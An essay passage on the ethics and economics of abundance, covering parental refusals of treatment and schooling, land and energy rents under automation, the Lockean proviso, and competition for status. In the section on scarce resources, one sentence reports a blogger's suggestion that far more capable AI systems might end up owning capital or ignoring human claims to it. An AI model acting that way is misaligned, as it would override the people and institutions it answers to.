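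Courts may let a parent refuse treatment even when it is very likely to cure the child. *Hamilton Health Sciences v. D.H.* (2014) concerned an 11-year-old First Nations girl in Ontario with acute lymphoblastic leukaemia. Her doctors thought chemotherapy had a 90 to 95 per cent chance of curing her, but her mother stopped it and turned to traditional medicine. The judge declined to have child protection officers intervene because he held that the mother was exercising a constitutionally protected aboriginal right. He clarified in 2015 that the child's best interests remained paramount. By then the cancer had returned and the girl had resumed chemotherapy.

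### How much parents may refuse

Douglas Diekema, an American paediatrician, offers a test for such cases in *Parental Refusals of Medical Treatment* (2004). He thinks the state should not override parents merely because they have chosen something less than the best for their child. Their refusal must put the child at significant risk of serious, imminent harm. The treatment must be necessary and proven to work, and its balance of benefits and burdens must be clearly better than that of the parents' own plan. The state must have no less intrusive way to prevent the harm. It must also be willing to intervene in all similar cases, and most parents should be able to agree that the intervention was reasonable.

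By this test, a refusal of leukaemia treatment in 1960 would probably have stood, since no treatment had proved effective. The same refusal today would meet every condition for overriding it, at least where modern treatment is available.

Lainie Friedman Ross, also a paediatrician, proposes a different kind of limit on parents in *Children, Families, and Health Care Decision-Making* (1998). Under what she calls constrained parental autonomy, parents may trade some of a child's interests against those of the rest of the family, as long as they meet the child's basic needs. For instance, they might turn down a slightly better treatment in a distant city because moving there would uproot their other children.

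The Australian ethicist Lynn Gillam developed a related tool for hospitals, the zone of parental discretion. Under it, doctors should accept parents' decision even if they think the alternative is better for the child, unless the decision will probably cause the child significant harm.

How abundance changes this zone depends on the baseline for harm. Suppose we can score a child's prospects, and the best available option rises from 50 to 100. If significant harm means ending up at least 30 below the best option, parents must now secure more than 70 for their child, where more than 20 used to be enough. But if it means falling below a fixed floor of 20, they may choose anything from 20 to 100, so their zone is much wider than before. Ross's basic needs look more like a fixed floor, although we may come to count more things as basic as they become easier to supply.

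Critics doubt that a harm threshold can replace the older standard of the child's best interests. Giles Birchley, in *Harm Is All You Need?* (2016), argues that serious harm is no easier to define than best interests and depends just as much on people's values. Johan Bester, in *The Harm Principle Cannot Replace the Best Interest Standard* (2018), holds that we need a view of the child's interests before we can say whether a decision harms the child. These objections are stronger when a threshold measures harm against the best option, because someone must then work out what is best for the child.

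English courts apply the best-interests standard directly, and it can count against treatment as well as for it. In 2017, the parents of Charlie Gard, a baby with a rare genetic disease, wanted to take him to the United States, where a doctor was willing to try an experimental therapy. They argued that a court could overrule them only if their plan risked significant harm. The Court of Appeal rejected this and upheld a decision to withdraw his life support. In this case the court, rather than the parents, kept a willing provider from treating a child, because the judges thought the therapy had almost no chance of helping him.

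### Schooling and an open future

In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the willing provider was a public school. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16, but three Amish fathers took their children out at 14 or 15, after eighth grade. They believed that high school would draw the children away from their religion and their farming community. The US Supreme Court ruled in their favour, partly on the grounds that another year or two of school would add little for children who were going to live as the Amish do and were learning practical skills at home.

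Justice William Douglas, who dissented in part, objected that the children might want a different life and that nobody had asked most of them. Feinberg develops this worry in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980). He argues that children have some rights they cannot use until they grow up but that others can violate now. Someone who cripples a baby, for example, violates her right to walk where she likes, though she can't yet walk. Similarly, parents may violate a child's right to choose her own life if they make most choices impossible before she is old enough to consider them.

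Even so, Feinberg had some sympathy with the ruling, because it seemed to him that eight years of basic schooling opened almost the same careers as ten. That reason would weaken if a free AI tutor could prepare almost any 14-year-old for almost any profession by 16. Parents who kept their children away for those two years would then close off far more careers than the Amish fathers did.

The philosopher Claudia Mills doubts that an open future is the right aim. In *The Child's Right to an Open Future?* (2003), she argues that parents cannot keep every option open, and that a child who tries a little of everything may never know any of it well. A girl who practises the violin for three hours a day has less time for gymnastics, and being raised within a religion from birth is different from studying several at school. If Mills is right, closing some options can't by itself violate a child's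 rights. Otherwise all parents would violate their children's rights, and more often as the number of options grew.

### Optional improvements

Many future refusals would leave a child healthy, unlike refusing chemotherapy, which leaves her dead or dying. Julian Savulescu, a philosopher who defends human enhancement, compares two cases in *Genetic Interventions and the Ethics of Enhancement of Human Beings* (2007). One child has a brilliant mind but needs a cheap dietary supplement to keep it. His parents don't bother, and his intelligence falls to normal. Another child has normal intelligence, and the same supplement would make her brilliant, but her parents don't bother either. Savulescu thinks that if the first parents act wrongly, so do the second.

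On the counterfactual account, both children suffer the same harm, since both have ordinary minds and could have had brilliant ones. On a historical baseline, only the boy loses anything. On a moralised baseline, whether they are harmed depends on whether children are entitled to be brilliant. Diekema's threshold would probably protect both sets of parents from state intervention, because ordinary intelligence is hard to describe as serious harm.

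Parents who decline an improvement can reply that the counterfactual account is being applied too narrowly, because the way they bring up their child may be good for her and the improvement might take some of that away. *Family Values* (Brighouse and Swift, 2014) argues that children need a close relationship with a parent who shares his interests and enthusiasms with them. A machine might read a bedtime story with better voices, but part of what the child enjoys is that her father is reading it. If the machine's care would add 10 to her welfare and losing time with her father would subtract 15, he does her no harm by switching it off.

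This reply is strong when the improvement competes with family life, as a machine parent or a distant boarding school would. It gives little support to parents who refuse the supplement, since a child can take a pill at breakfast and still spend the day on her family's farm. It also gives little support to parents who refuse leukaemia treatment, because a child who dies cannot grow up in her parents' way of life.

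It may not fully answer Bostrom's example of the perfect substitute for a parent either. If the machine gives the child everything he gets from a close relationship, and more of it, then he is worse off in his parents' care. Brighouse and Swift would still leave him with his parents, because they think adults also have a strong interest in raising children and may do so if they are good enough at it. That would justify the parents in keeping him, but he would still be worse off.

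### Dependent adults

Adults with dementia or a brain injury, for example, can also depend on someone else for access to goods. The British judge Lord Goff considered such a patient in the case of Anthony Bland, a young man left permanently unconscious. In a passage that Oxford University Press reproduces, Goff says that a doctor who stops life support allows the patient to die of his existing condition, whereas an interloper who switches off the same machine interferes with the doctor's treatment.

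A relative with legal authority to decide for the patient fits neither description neatly. A daughter who refuses treatment because her father always said he would not want it is carrying out his choice. If she refuses it to protect her inheritance, she is much more like the interloper, even though the doctor hears the same refusal. A small child has never been an adult, so a guardian has no earlier adult wishes to follow.

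In England, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires anyone who decides for such an adult to act in his best interests and to consider his wishes, beliefs and values, including those he held before he lost capacity. These can outweigh the chance of a longer life, as they did in *Wye Valley NHS Trust v B* (2015). Mr B, a 73-year-old man with a long-standing mental illness, had a badly infected foot and would probably die within days unless surgeons amputated it. He lacked the capacity to decide but fiercely opposed the operation. The judge refused to authorise it, although it might have given him a few more years.

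The judge's decision would have been harder if the operation had been safer and Mr B could have expected to live longer after it. It would also have been harder if a drug could have restored his capacity to decide, since he could then have given or refused consent himself. If such a drug existed for dementia, a relative who refused it on a patient's behalf would also be prolonging their own authority over the patient.

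## Using up land, energy and other things that stay scarce

If a man builds a house on the last empty plot above a bay, nobody else can build there, even if machines would put up a house for anyone who asked. He has used a contested resource, and how much other people lose depends on what they could have done with the plot. By contrast, when a mother refuses a cure for her son, the clinic can give the medicine to the next child.

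The harm from using a scarce resource also depends on how long that use keeps others out. Eden and Kuruc (2024) sort natural resources by what remains after somebody uses them, in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*. Oil is gone once someone burns it. Fish breed, so people can catch some every year without running out. Farmland and sunlight remain, so a farmer keeps others off a field only until he leaves it. Today he usually leaves it within a lifetime, but if medicine let owners live for a thousand years, others could wait much longer.

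### How cheap goods raise the price of land

Suppose two people each have an income of 10. Each spends 8 on manufactured goods and 2 on renting land, so their landlord receives 4. Machines then make the goods so cheap that each tenant can buy all they want for 1. If land is the only other thing they want to buy, each bids the remaining 9 for it, and the landlord receives 18. The amount of land hasn't changed, so if the tenants still split it equally, each has as much as before.

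This happens only because the tenants stop wanting more goods. If the price of goods fell to an eighth and each tenant bought eight times as many, each would still spend 8, and the landlord would still receive 4. If they bought ten times as many, they would spend 10 each and have nothing left for land.

Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, derives a general version of this result. It is a preprint that has not been through peer review. Song states that AI tools helped to derive the algebra and draft the text, and that a person still had to make a final check of the proofs. In the model, people own land and a basic resource, which they can either consume directly or turn into automated goods. If *M* is the total amount of the resource and *qX* is the part that goes into automated goods, then

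total land rent = (β/γ)(*M* − *qX*),

where β and γ measure how much people value land and direct consumption of the resource.

Song assumes logarithmic utility, so each person spends β/γ times as much on land as on consuming the resource directly. If everyone has the same β and γ, total rent is also β/γ times total direct consumption. Direct consumption is *M* − *qX*, the amount of the resource that does not go into automated goods. The equation is therefore correct under these assumptions, but it could fail if people's tastes differed or if higher rents led someone to create more land.

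If *M* is 20 and β equals γ, cutting *qX* from 16 to 2 raises the rent from 4 to 18, as in the example. The example differs slightly from Song's model because its tenants paid rent out of a total income of 20, whereas rent in the model is extra income for whoever owns the land.

In this model, automation raises rents if and only if people end up devoting fewer real resources to automated goods. A price close to zero does not by itself raise rents. When everyone is alike, the result depends on ρ, the percentage by which the value of one more unit of the automated good falls when people have 1 per cent more of it. Rents rise if ρ is above 1, stay the same if it is 1, and fall if it is below 1. In Song's simulations, in which each person owns 10 units of the resource, automation raised the price of land by about 7.1 when ρ was 1.8 and lowered it by about 3.7 when ρ was 0.6.

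Food probably has a high ρ, since people eat enough and then stop. For new inventions it may be much lower. In a 2026 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Philip Trammell imagined a Mongolian several centuries ago trying to predict what people would buy once machines made everything cheap. He might have expected them to get their fill of horses, yogurt and yurts and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found so many new things to buy that singers still receive a negligible share of spending. The same could happen with land if inventors keep giving rich people other things to want. Alex Imas, another economist in the interview, said that nobody has the demand data to settle the question.

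Land prices haven't simply followed incomes in the past either. In *No Price Like Home*, Knoll, Schularick and Steger (2017) compiled annual house prices for 14 advanced economies since 1870. Adjusted for inflation, prices stayed flat until the middle of the twentieth century, although people became much richer and factories made many goods far cheaper. Prices then rose strongly, and higher land prices explain about 80 per cent of the increase since the Second World War. In an earlier version of the paper, Steger, Knoll and Schularick (2015) found that land prices in these countries had roughly doubled in real terms in the previous 30 years.

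The flat decades suggest that something can offset the effect of higher incomes. Railways and cars probably helped, because they brought much more land within reach of cities. The later rise fits the example of the two tenants better, but planning laws that restrict building, which governments could change, may have caused much of it.

### Why a higher price need not mean a larger loss

When the rent rises from 4 to 18, losing a strip of land should still hurt a tenant about as much as it did before, because each tenant has the same plot and uses it in the same way. The rent is 4.5 times as high because money is now less useful to the tenants, who already have all the goods they want.

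We can calculate both effects in Song's model by setting β and γ to 1 and having two people each use half a unit of land. At the margin, an extra unit of land is worth 2 units of welfare to each of them, both before and after automation. An extra unit of the resource is worth 1/2 before automation, when each person directly consumes 2 units, and 1/9 afterward, when each consumes 9. The price of land is the value of land divided by the value of the resource, so it rises from 2 ÷ 1/2 = 4 to 2 ÷ 1/9 = 18. The whole increase comes from the lower value of the resource, so a thief who took a small strip of land would do the same harm as before.

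A higher rent also doesn't by itself leave anyone with less land. Suppose one of the two people owns all of it, and both have the same purchasing power, meaning the same amount of the resource left after buying automated goods. Under Song's formula for sharing the land, the owner uses three quarters and the other person a quarter, whether total rent is 4 or 18. The landless person's share falls only if her purchasing power grows more slowly than the owner's. If she had a tenth of their combined purchasing power instead of half, she would use only a twentieth of the land. This doesn't settle whether someone who outbids her has harmed her.

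The harm per acre grows only if the land can do more for people. A field might grow enough food for one family. If someone turns it into a private lawn, that family has to eat less. Later, solar panels on the same field could power machines that treat a thousand patients. If no other power is available, keeping the lawn leaves those patients untreated. The lawn's opportunity cost, which is the value of the best use given up for it, has risen greatly even though the field is the same size.

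Better technology doesn't always have this effect. Suppose each acre yields *a* units of some service, people have *s* acres, and *v*(*as*) is the welfare they get from the total. One more acre is worth *a* × *v*′(*as*). An improvement raises *a*, but it also makes the service more plentiful, which lowers *v*′, the value of one more unit. The acre's value rises only if ρ, now measured for the service that land provides, is below 1. With wheat it would probably fall, because if every acre yielded ten times as much, people would hardly notice losing one. The harm per acre grows when people use the extra output for something they keep wanting more of, such as years of healthy life.

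Trammell mentions a use for energy that might have no limit. A classical utilitarian, who wants as much total happiness as possible, could use extra energy to create more happy beings. If each new being counts as much as the last, doubling the number that a given amount of energy can support also doubles the loss from wasting that energy. Someone who thinks nobody loses anything when a happy person is never created would not count the waste as harm.

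The opportunity cost of using computing power may already be rising. Patel claims that an H100, an Nvidia chip used for AI, costs more to rent now than it did three years ago, even though much better chips exist. He says this is because smarter models can do more valuable work with each hour on the chip. He gave no price data in the interview, but if he is right, someone who leaves an H100 idle today wastes more than they would have three years ago.

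But a fixed supply of chips doesn't guarantee this. In one of Song's simulations, demand for the output stayed fixed while technology got more out of each chip, and total rent on the chips fell from about 64 to almost nothing. In another, a hard limit on total output continued to constrain people, and rent rose from about 446 to 607.

Counting the people who want a resource can also overstate the harm of taking it. Suppose a thousand households would like the plot above the bay. Only one of them could have had it if the man had not built there, so on the counterfactual account he has deprived only that household. When more households want the plot, it is more likely that the next in line would have got a great deal out of it, but we still can't multiply its loss by a thousand.

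### How much income resources might take

About 5 per cent of the world's income currently goes to natural resources, according to Trammell and Patel's December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*. The estimate comes from Eden and Kuruc, who counted fuels, minerals, timber, cropland and pasture. They found that the share had stayed low for half a century, with no overall rise or fall, while the world's population doubled. Trammell and Patel note that the share would be much higher if it included urban land, which is valuable mainly because it is near other people.

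Resource prices can rise even if the share of income spent on resources stays constant. If world income grew a hundredfold and resource owners still received 5 per cent of it, they would get a hundred times as much for the same fields and mines.

Trammell and Patel expect the share itself to rise eventually, although it "may stay low for a long time". They think it will presumably reach 100 per cent if people approach the limits of technology and fill the world with solar panels and robot factories. They reason that machines will replace human labour in production and can build more machines, but not more land or sunlight, so the owners of land and energy will eventually be able to charge more and more.

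This would take the world back towards the economy of the Malthusian age, before the Industrial Revolution. According to *The Economics of Transformative AI*, land was then the most important factor of production, and an additional worker produced barely enough to live on.

Eden and Kuruc, by contrast, see the flat trend as strong evidence that the share won't grow substantially. But they are considering a human population that settles near a size the world has already experienced. A planet covered in robot factories could use far more land and energy than any such population, so the two forecasts conflict less than they seem to.

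Abundance would also affect the prices of different kinds of land very differently. Trammell and Patel suggest that people with quadrillions of dollars might bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach, but would have no interest in the million or so family homes around Kansas City. They calculate that the price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. They argue that homeowners mostly pay for an ageing building and closeness to other people, and they expect both to matter less. Fencing off a suburban garden may therefore take very little from others, whereas the very rich would pay almost anything for the beach.

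Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, instead predict a shortage of physical equipment such as computers and robots. They expect that once machines can do all essential work, this equipment will grow more slowly than anything else production needs, so its share of income will rise towards 100 per cent. However, their model contains neither land nor energy, so it can't show whether there would eventually be too little of either for the equipment. Trammell and Patel also expect the owners of machines to receive most of the income for a long time, so the disagreement is about what happens after that.

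The economist Brian Albrecht doubts that resources would ever take nearly all the income. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he points out that capital can grow without limit only if further investment always earns enough to attract savers. That condition fails if each new machine adds less than the one before, for instance because production also needs land. On this view, scarce land might stop the growth of machines before resources took so large a share.

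In *Dos Capital*, a blog post replying to Trammell and Patel, Zvi writes that it is unwise to assume today's property rights would survive. AI systems far more capable than people might end up owning the capital, or might ignore human claims to it. He also asks what anyone would do with the Andromeda galaxy. This matters for harm as well as envy, because claiming a galaxy takes nothing from people who could never have used it.

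Some shortages are local and may be temporary. An opinion piece in Fair Observer describes American counties where the grid can deliver only a limited amount of reliable power until engineers upgrade it, which takes about a decade. A company that signs up for the last of that power keeps it from everyone else in the county until the upgrade is finished. Water rights in the dry western states are harder to expand, and most already have owners.

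### Enough and as good

In *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke argued that people can come to own unowned land by working on it, at least where there is "enough, and as good" left for others. Later philosophers call this condition the Lockean proviso. Locke compared taking land this way to taking a long drink from a river, which gives a thirsty man no reason to complain if he still has a whole river of the same water.

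Taken literally, the proviso might forbid all ownership of land. The American philosopher Robert Nozick explains why in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Suppose someone eventually finds no good land left. Whoever took the last good plot broke the proviso by leaving her without one. The person who took the plot before that also broke it, because he left the last taker with nothing to take rightfully. The same reasoning applies to each earlier taker, back to the first.

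Nozick avoids this by weakening the condition. A person may take a plot even if others lose the chance to take one themselves, as long as those others are no worse off overall than if everyone could still use the land freely. He counts everything that private ownership gives them, including jobs and cheaper goods. He thinks societies with private property are so much more productive that people in them would rarely fall below this baseline outside a catastrophe. Locke had made a similar comparison when he wrote that a king in America was worse fed, housed and clothed than a day labourer in England.

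Suppose a woman would have a welfare of 5 in a world where nobody owned land. In her rich society she has 90 without owning any, and a spare plot would raise her to 95. If someone else takes the plot, he harms her by 5 on the counterfactual account, or by 20 if better technology meant that the plot would have raised her to 110. Nozick's proviso allows him to take it in both cases, because 90 is far above 5. Abundance therefore makes the taking more harmful on the counterfactual account, while Nozick's proviso lets an owner take more as the landless become richer for other reasons.

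Nozick's proviso does set a limit. Nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes, and the same applies if his becomes the only one because the others dry up. In a world run by machines, energy might be the equivalent. A company that controlled every source of power could cut people off from food, medicine and transport and leave them worse off than hunters and gatherers. Doing so would break the proviso, however rich its customers had been before.

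He treats inventors differently from owners of water holes. A researcher who makes a new drug from chemicals that anyone can easily get may refuse to sell it, because other people still have everything they would have had without him. A person who uses up a contested resource can't always say the same, because the land or oil would have been there without him.

In *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995), the philosopher G. A. Cohen challenges Nozick's baseline. Nozick asks how the landless would have done if nobody had taken the land, but Cohen points out that one of them might have taken it instead, or they might all have owned it jointly and decided together how to use it. A landless worker could be better off than in a world without ownership and still much worse off than in either alternative. If we compare her position with what she would have had in those alternatives, the baseline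 rises with technology, because a person who owned the land today, or had a say over it, could do far more with it than a hunter could.

One objection is that much of the increase comes from inventors and investors, who might never have made the land so productive if they couldn't own any. In a related defence of ownership, *The Institution of Property* (1994), the philosopher David Schmidtz argues that people who share land without rules often ruin it, so somebody may need to take it if anything good is to be left for those who come later. He adds that latecomers usually live far better than the first settlers did. This is a good reason to allow private ownership, but it doesn't show that owners should keep all the gains from it. The man above the bay didn't invent the machines that made his plot more useful, and the woman who missed out may have contributed as much to them as he did.

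If the baseline rose so far that taking land was wrong whenever someone else could have gained from it, almost nobody could use any land. The households that want the plot above the bay also can't all be entitled to it, since it has room for only one.

Hillel Steiner, another philosopher, avoids this difficulty in *An Essay on Rights* (1994) by giving people equal claims to the value of natural resources. Owners pay the value of their sites, excluding anything built on them, into a fund that everyone shares equally. The man can keep his plot if he pays for it, and every household that missed out receives the same compensation.

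How much each person would receive depends on the share of income that goes to resources. At 5 per cent, dividing all the rent equally would give everyone 5 per cent of the average income, and somewhat more if it included urban land. Imas doubts that a land tax could pay for the programmes people would want after widespread automation. But if average income rose a hundredfold and the share stayed at 5 per cent, each person would receive five times today's average income. If the share ever approached 100 per cent, the fund would pay out almost everything the world produced, and someone with no claim on it would have almost no income.

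## How competition for rank grows as people get richer

A household that doesn't get the plot above the bay could take its payment from Steiner's fund and rent somewhere nearly as good. The fund would do much less for a man who wants to own the largest yacht in the harbour. If everyone receives the same payment, his rivals can buy larger yachts too, so a bigger boat wouldn't raise his rank.

The British economist Fred Hirsch called such goods positional in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). As Cooper and García-Peñalosa (1998) explain in *Status Effects and Negative Utility Growth*, he contrasted them with material goods, which industry can reproduce. His positional goods included works of art, access to the countryside and leadership jobs. He expected growth to frustrate people, because they would compete with ever more money for a fixed supply. He compared this to a crowd in which everyone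 stands on tiptoe and nobody sees better.

Hirsch's examples mix goods that are scarce because of rank with goods that are merely fixed in supply. One way to tell them apart is to imagine doubling what everyone has. Most people would be better off with twice as much quiet countryside, but nobody would move up the ranking if every yacht doubled in length. Countryside is a contested resource, while yachts bought for their rank are positional goods in the strict sense. Many goods are both, such as the house above the bay. Its owner would enjoy the view even if everyone had one, but the view may also impress visitors because few people have one.

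Some people want high rank because they enjoy coming first, while others need what it brings them. In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, the American economist Robert Frank points out that a family that spends less on housing than its neighbours may have to send its children to below-average schools. Abundance could end this competition for housing near good schools if machines made every school excellent, but it couldn't create more places at the top of a class or let more than one person enjoy being the best.

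### A contest for one prize

Economists often study such competition with a model that Gordon Tullock, another American economist, made standard. Two people compete for a prize worth 100 to each of them. Each decides how much to spend without knowing the other's choice, and neither gets any of the money back. If one spends *x* and the other spends *y*, the one who spends *x* wins with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*). Her expected gain is

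100*x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*.

Spending one more unit increases her expected winnings by 100*y*/(*x* + *y*)², so she should keep spending until that gain falls to 1. If both contestants reason this way, *x* equals *y* and 100/(4*x*) = 1, so each spends 25. Together they spend half the value of the prize, yet each has the same even chance of winning as if both had spent one unit.

They would do better to agree on a limit. If both spent only 10, each could expect to gain 40 instead of 25. But if one keeps to the limit, the other does best by spending about 22, which raises her chance of winning to 68 per cent. This increases her expected gain to about 47 and reduces her rival's from 40 to about 22. His loss is a positional externality, the loss one person causes others by moving ahead of them in a ranking they care about.

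If the prize becomes worth 1,000 to each contestant, each spends 250, ten times as much as before. The amount of money one contestant can cost the other by breaking an agreement also grows tenfold.

This doesn't mean they lose ten times as much welfare. Someone who earns 100 and spends 25 gives up the same share of her income as someone who earns 1,000 and spends 250. The contest takes a larger share only if people's willingness to pay for the prize grows faster than their income. That could happen if, like the tenants who bid up the rent on their land, they had run out of other things to buy, but then they would hardly miss the money.

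Somebody wins the prize, so its value isn't lost. Overcoming Bias' *The Model to Beat* makes this point more generally. If each person's well-being depends only on her percentile rank in income, and social welfare is the sum of everyone's well-being, the total is always the same. One person's rise can still leave another much worse off, but competition lowers the total only through what people give up to compete.

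What people give up when they compete for rank depends on where the spending goes. In Song's model of land, tenants who bid up the rent hand money to the owner, who can spend it. In *The Equilibrium Distribution of Income and the Market for Status*, Becker, Murphy and Werning (2003) consider an economy in which people can buy status positions in much the same way. If a hospital sells the right to name its new wing, the winning bid can pay for nurses. But two rivals who keep buying longer yachts use up steel, energy and labour.

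Even then, the waste is serious only if those resources had some other good use. Amegashie (2024), in *The Importance of Social Status in a Rent-Seeking Society*, finds that the effect of people caring more about status depends partly on the opportunity cost of the unproductive effort they put into seeking it. If machines build both yachts from materials and energy that nobody else wants, the rivals waste almost nothing, however high the price. But a pianist who practises fourteen hours a day only to stay ahead of another pianist loses time she could have used for something else, and machines can't replace it.

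### When companies can sell more prestige

Hirsch assumed positional goods were in fixed supply, but Cooper and García-Peñalosa observe that companies keep inventing new ones. Designer jeans developed from clothes for manual labour, and expensive trainers from sports shoes. If companies can keep doing this, richer societies might devote more and more of their inventiveness to status.

In their model, people divide their income between an ordinary good and a status good. Leaving out some notation, a person's utility is

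ln(*qy*) + *s* × (number of peers she outranks − number who outrank her),

where *y* is how much of the ordinary good she buys, *q* is its quality, and *s* is the prestige of the status good, which determines how much each comparison matters to her. Her rank depends on how much of the status good she buys. Companies do research to improve *q* or *s*, and advertising that makes people more sensitive to rank counts as an increase in *s*.

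Everyone in a peer group has the same income, and they all choose at once how much of the status good to buy. Nobody can safely settle on a fixed amount, because a rival could buy slightly more. In equilibrium, each person therefore picks an amount at random from a range that begins at zero. Someone who buys none is certain to come last, and in a group of *N* people she loses *s* for each of the other *N* − 1 members. Since people are willing to choose any amount in the range, every amount must give the same expected utility. So everyone expects to do as well as someone who spends nothing on status and comes last.

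An increase in *s* therefore makes everyone in the group worse off. In a group of two, raising *s* from 0.1 to 1 increases the average share of income that members spend on the status good from about 9 per cent to 57 per cent. Each still outranks the other half the time, but has less of the ordinary good.

As people spend more on status goods, companies earn more from making those goods more prestigious and less from improving ordinary goods, so they move their researchers from ordinary goods to status goods. Eventually every researcher works on prestige, ordinary goods stop improving, and utility falls at a constant rate. The published version of the paper, Cooper, García-Peñalosa and Funk (2001), reaches the same conclusion.

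The result depends on strong assumptions. In the 1998 version, a fixed number of workers make the goods, so total output never changes. Growth consists entirely of better or more prestigious products, so the model doesn't directly describe an economy in which machines make far more of everything. In the model, companies can also raise prestige without limit, and people spend more on the status good when its prestige rises but no more on the ordinary good when its quality rises. Cooper and García-Peñalosa call their long-run conclusion extreme because of this last assumption. They say that with other utility functions, utility could rise, fall or stay the same, but would always grow more slowly than it could. This weaker claim is more believable, and it still implies that competition for status would waste some of the benefits of progress.

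Companies may also find it harder to raise a product's prestige than the model assumes. Friedman notes in *The Economics of Status* that people who never see an advertisement, or don't believe it, don't associate the product with status, so they lose no status by not buying it. For example, musicians may not care about a watch that their banker neighbors envy.

A product may not need much advertising to become a status symbol. Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling*, simulated the daily lives of artificial agents and varied how much the agents could see of each other. When the agents interacted socially, they went from wanting useful things to pursuing status, and their demand for some goods rose with the price. This happened even with invented goods, so the agents can't simply have been repeating what they had learned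 about real luxury brands. But they may have picked up the general habit of wanting expensive things from human writing, and people might behave differently.

### Staying put while others get richer

Everyone in Cooper and García-Peñalosa's peer groups has the same income, whereas Hopkins and Kornienko (2004), in *Running to Keep in the Same Place*, study a society in which incomes differ. People care about both what they consume and their rank in the consumption of one visible good, such as cars. Because each person's rank depends on what others buy, everyone spends too much on the visible good. In a richer society, almost everyone spends more on it than in a poorer one, and people have lower utility at each level of income. In an earlier version, Hopkins and Kornienko (2002) also find that people in the richer society spend a higher proportion of their income on the visible good.

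In a simplified example, a woman's welfare is the money she has left after buying a car, multiplied by the share of people whose cars cost less than hers. Incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 100. If everyone else spends half their income on a car, the share of people she outranks is proportional to what she spends, *x*. Her welfare is then proportional to (income − *x*) × *x*, which is largest when she spends half her income too.

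Now suppose incomes still run from 0 to 100, but more people are near the top. The share who earn less than *z* is (*z*/100)², so only a quarter earn less than 50. A slightly better car now gets her past more people. She does best by choosing the *x* that makes (income − *x*) × *x*² as large as possible, which is two thirds of her income. Everyone else also spends two thirds of their income.

| Situation | Income | Spent on car | Money left | Share outranked | Welfare |
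|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread incomes | 50 | 25 | 25 | 1/2 | 12.5 |
| Richer society, same income | 50 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 1/4 | 4.2 |
| Richer society, same rank | 70.7 | 47.1 | 23.6 | 1/2 | 11.8 |
| Everyone's income doubles | 100 | 50 | 50 | 1/2 | 25 |

The 2004 result is about someone who earns 50 in both societies. In the richer one, she outranks fewer people and spends more on her car. The result therefore applies to a person whose income stays the same while others' incomes rise. It doesn't mean that growth makes everyone worse off, because in real economies most people's incomes rise too.

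For someone who keeps her rank, the outcome depends on how incomes grow. If everyone's income doubles, the woman in the middle has twice as much money left after buying her car and is twice as well off. But in the society with more people near the top, the woman in the middle earns 70.7 instead of 50 and is slightly worse off, because she spends slightly more than the extra income on her car.

In *Status, Affluence, and Inequality*, Hopkins and Kornienko (2009) prove more general versions of both results. Raising the lowest incomes helps the people who have them, but it can intensify competition so much that people in the middle end up worse off, even if their own incomes rise. If everyone's income rises and the gaps between people stay the same or widen, some people gain and nobody ends up worse off.

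Wider income gaps could reduce competition for rank. Collins, in *Does equality increase conspicuous consumption?*, explains that when many people have similar incomes, a small display of wealth can put someone ahead of a lot of them, which makes displays more rewarding. A policy that gave everyone nearly the same generous income might therefore lead to fiercer competition over whatever still set them apart.

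Whether higher incomes at the top change what poorer people spend depends on whether people care only about their rank or also about how far behind they are. Hopkins (2021) explains in *Cardinal Sins?* that in models based on rank alone, each person has to stay ahead only of those below her, so if a billionaire's income doubles, nobody poorer changes what they buy. In Hopkins's own model, people also mind the size of the gap, and higher incomes at the top can lead the middle classes to spend more and leave them worse off, although their own incomes haven't changed. Komlos and Salamon, in *The Poverty of Growth with Interdependent Utility Functions*, argue that growth can even lower total welfare if people are envious and the gains are unequal enough.

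These models predict very different effects if automation makes the owners of machines vastly richer than everyone else. If only rank matters, the owners can buy what they like without affecting the people below them, but if gaps matter, every palace they build may do some harm. Hopkins cites a study that tested the two ideas directly and found that a mixture of rank and distance fitted the data best. He also points to evidence that spending by the rich affects what other people spend, which a model based only on rank can't explain.

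### Frank's arms races

Frank describes a choice between a house of 4,000 square feet when others have 6,000 and a house of 3,000 square feet when others have 2,000. Most people, he reports, choose the smaller house that is larger than everyone else's. But most also say they would rather have four weeks' holiday when others have six than two weeks when others have one. Housing therefore seems to be more positional than leisure, meaning that its value depends more on how much others have.

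Frank argues that people buy too much housing and take too little time off because they care more about their rank in housing than in leisure. A person who works longer to pay for a larger house rises in the ranking that matters more to her and falls in the other. When everyone does this, nobody moves up, and everyone has less free time. He compares this to two countries that cut domestic spending to buy weapons and end up no safer. This competition would stop if rank mattered equally for everything, because the loss of rank in leisure would cancel the gain in housing.

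An arms race for rank does harm by diverting resources from things whose value depends less on what others have. If abundance gave everyone as much of those things as they wanted, the diversion would do little harm. But free time, quiet surroundings and years of health could remain valuable and scarce, and people might still sacrifice them for rank.

Frank argues that arms races also spread down the income scale. When top earners build larger houses, people just below them come to expect larger houses too, and so on down to families in the middle. The median new house in the United States grew from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001, which Frank says was more than twice the increase that traditional theories predict from income growth. The figures fit his account, although easier borrowing or changes in building costs could also have made houses larger.

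Frank has proposed a progressive consumption tax as a remedy. *Leapfrogging over the Joneses* (2020) describes such a tax as one that falls on high levels of consumption but not on high levels of saving. A household would report its income and subtract its savings, and the state would tax the rest at rates that rise with spending. A family that saved most of a large income would pay much less than one that spent the same income on a mansion.

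The two-person contest shows why Frank thinks such a tax could cost people very little. Suppose the state charges one unit of tax for every unit a contestant spends. Each then spends 12.5 on the contest and pays 12.5 in tax, for the same total of 25 as before, and still has an even chance of winning. But together they now waste only 25 on the contest instead of 50, and the 25 collected in tax can pay for something useful.

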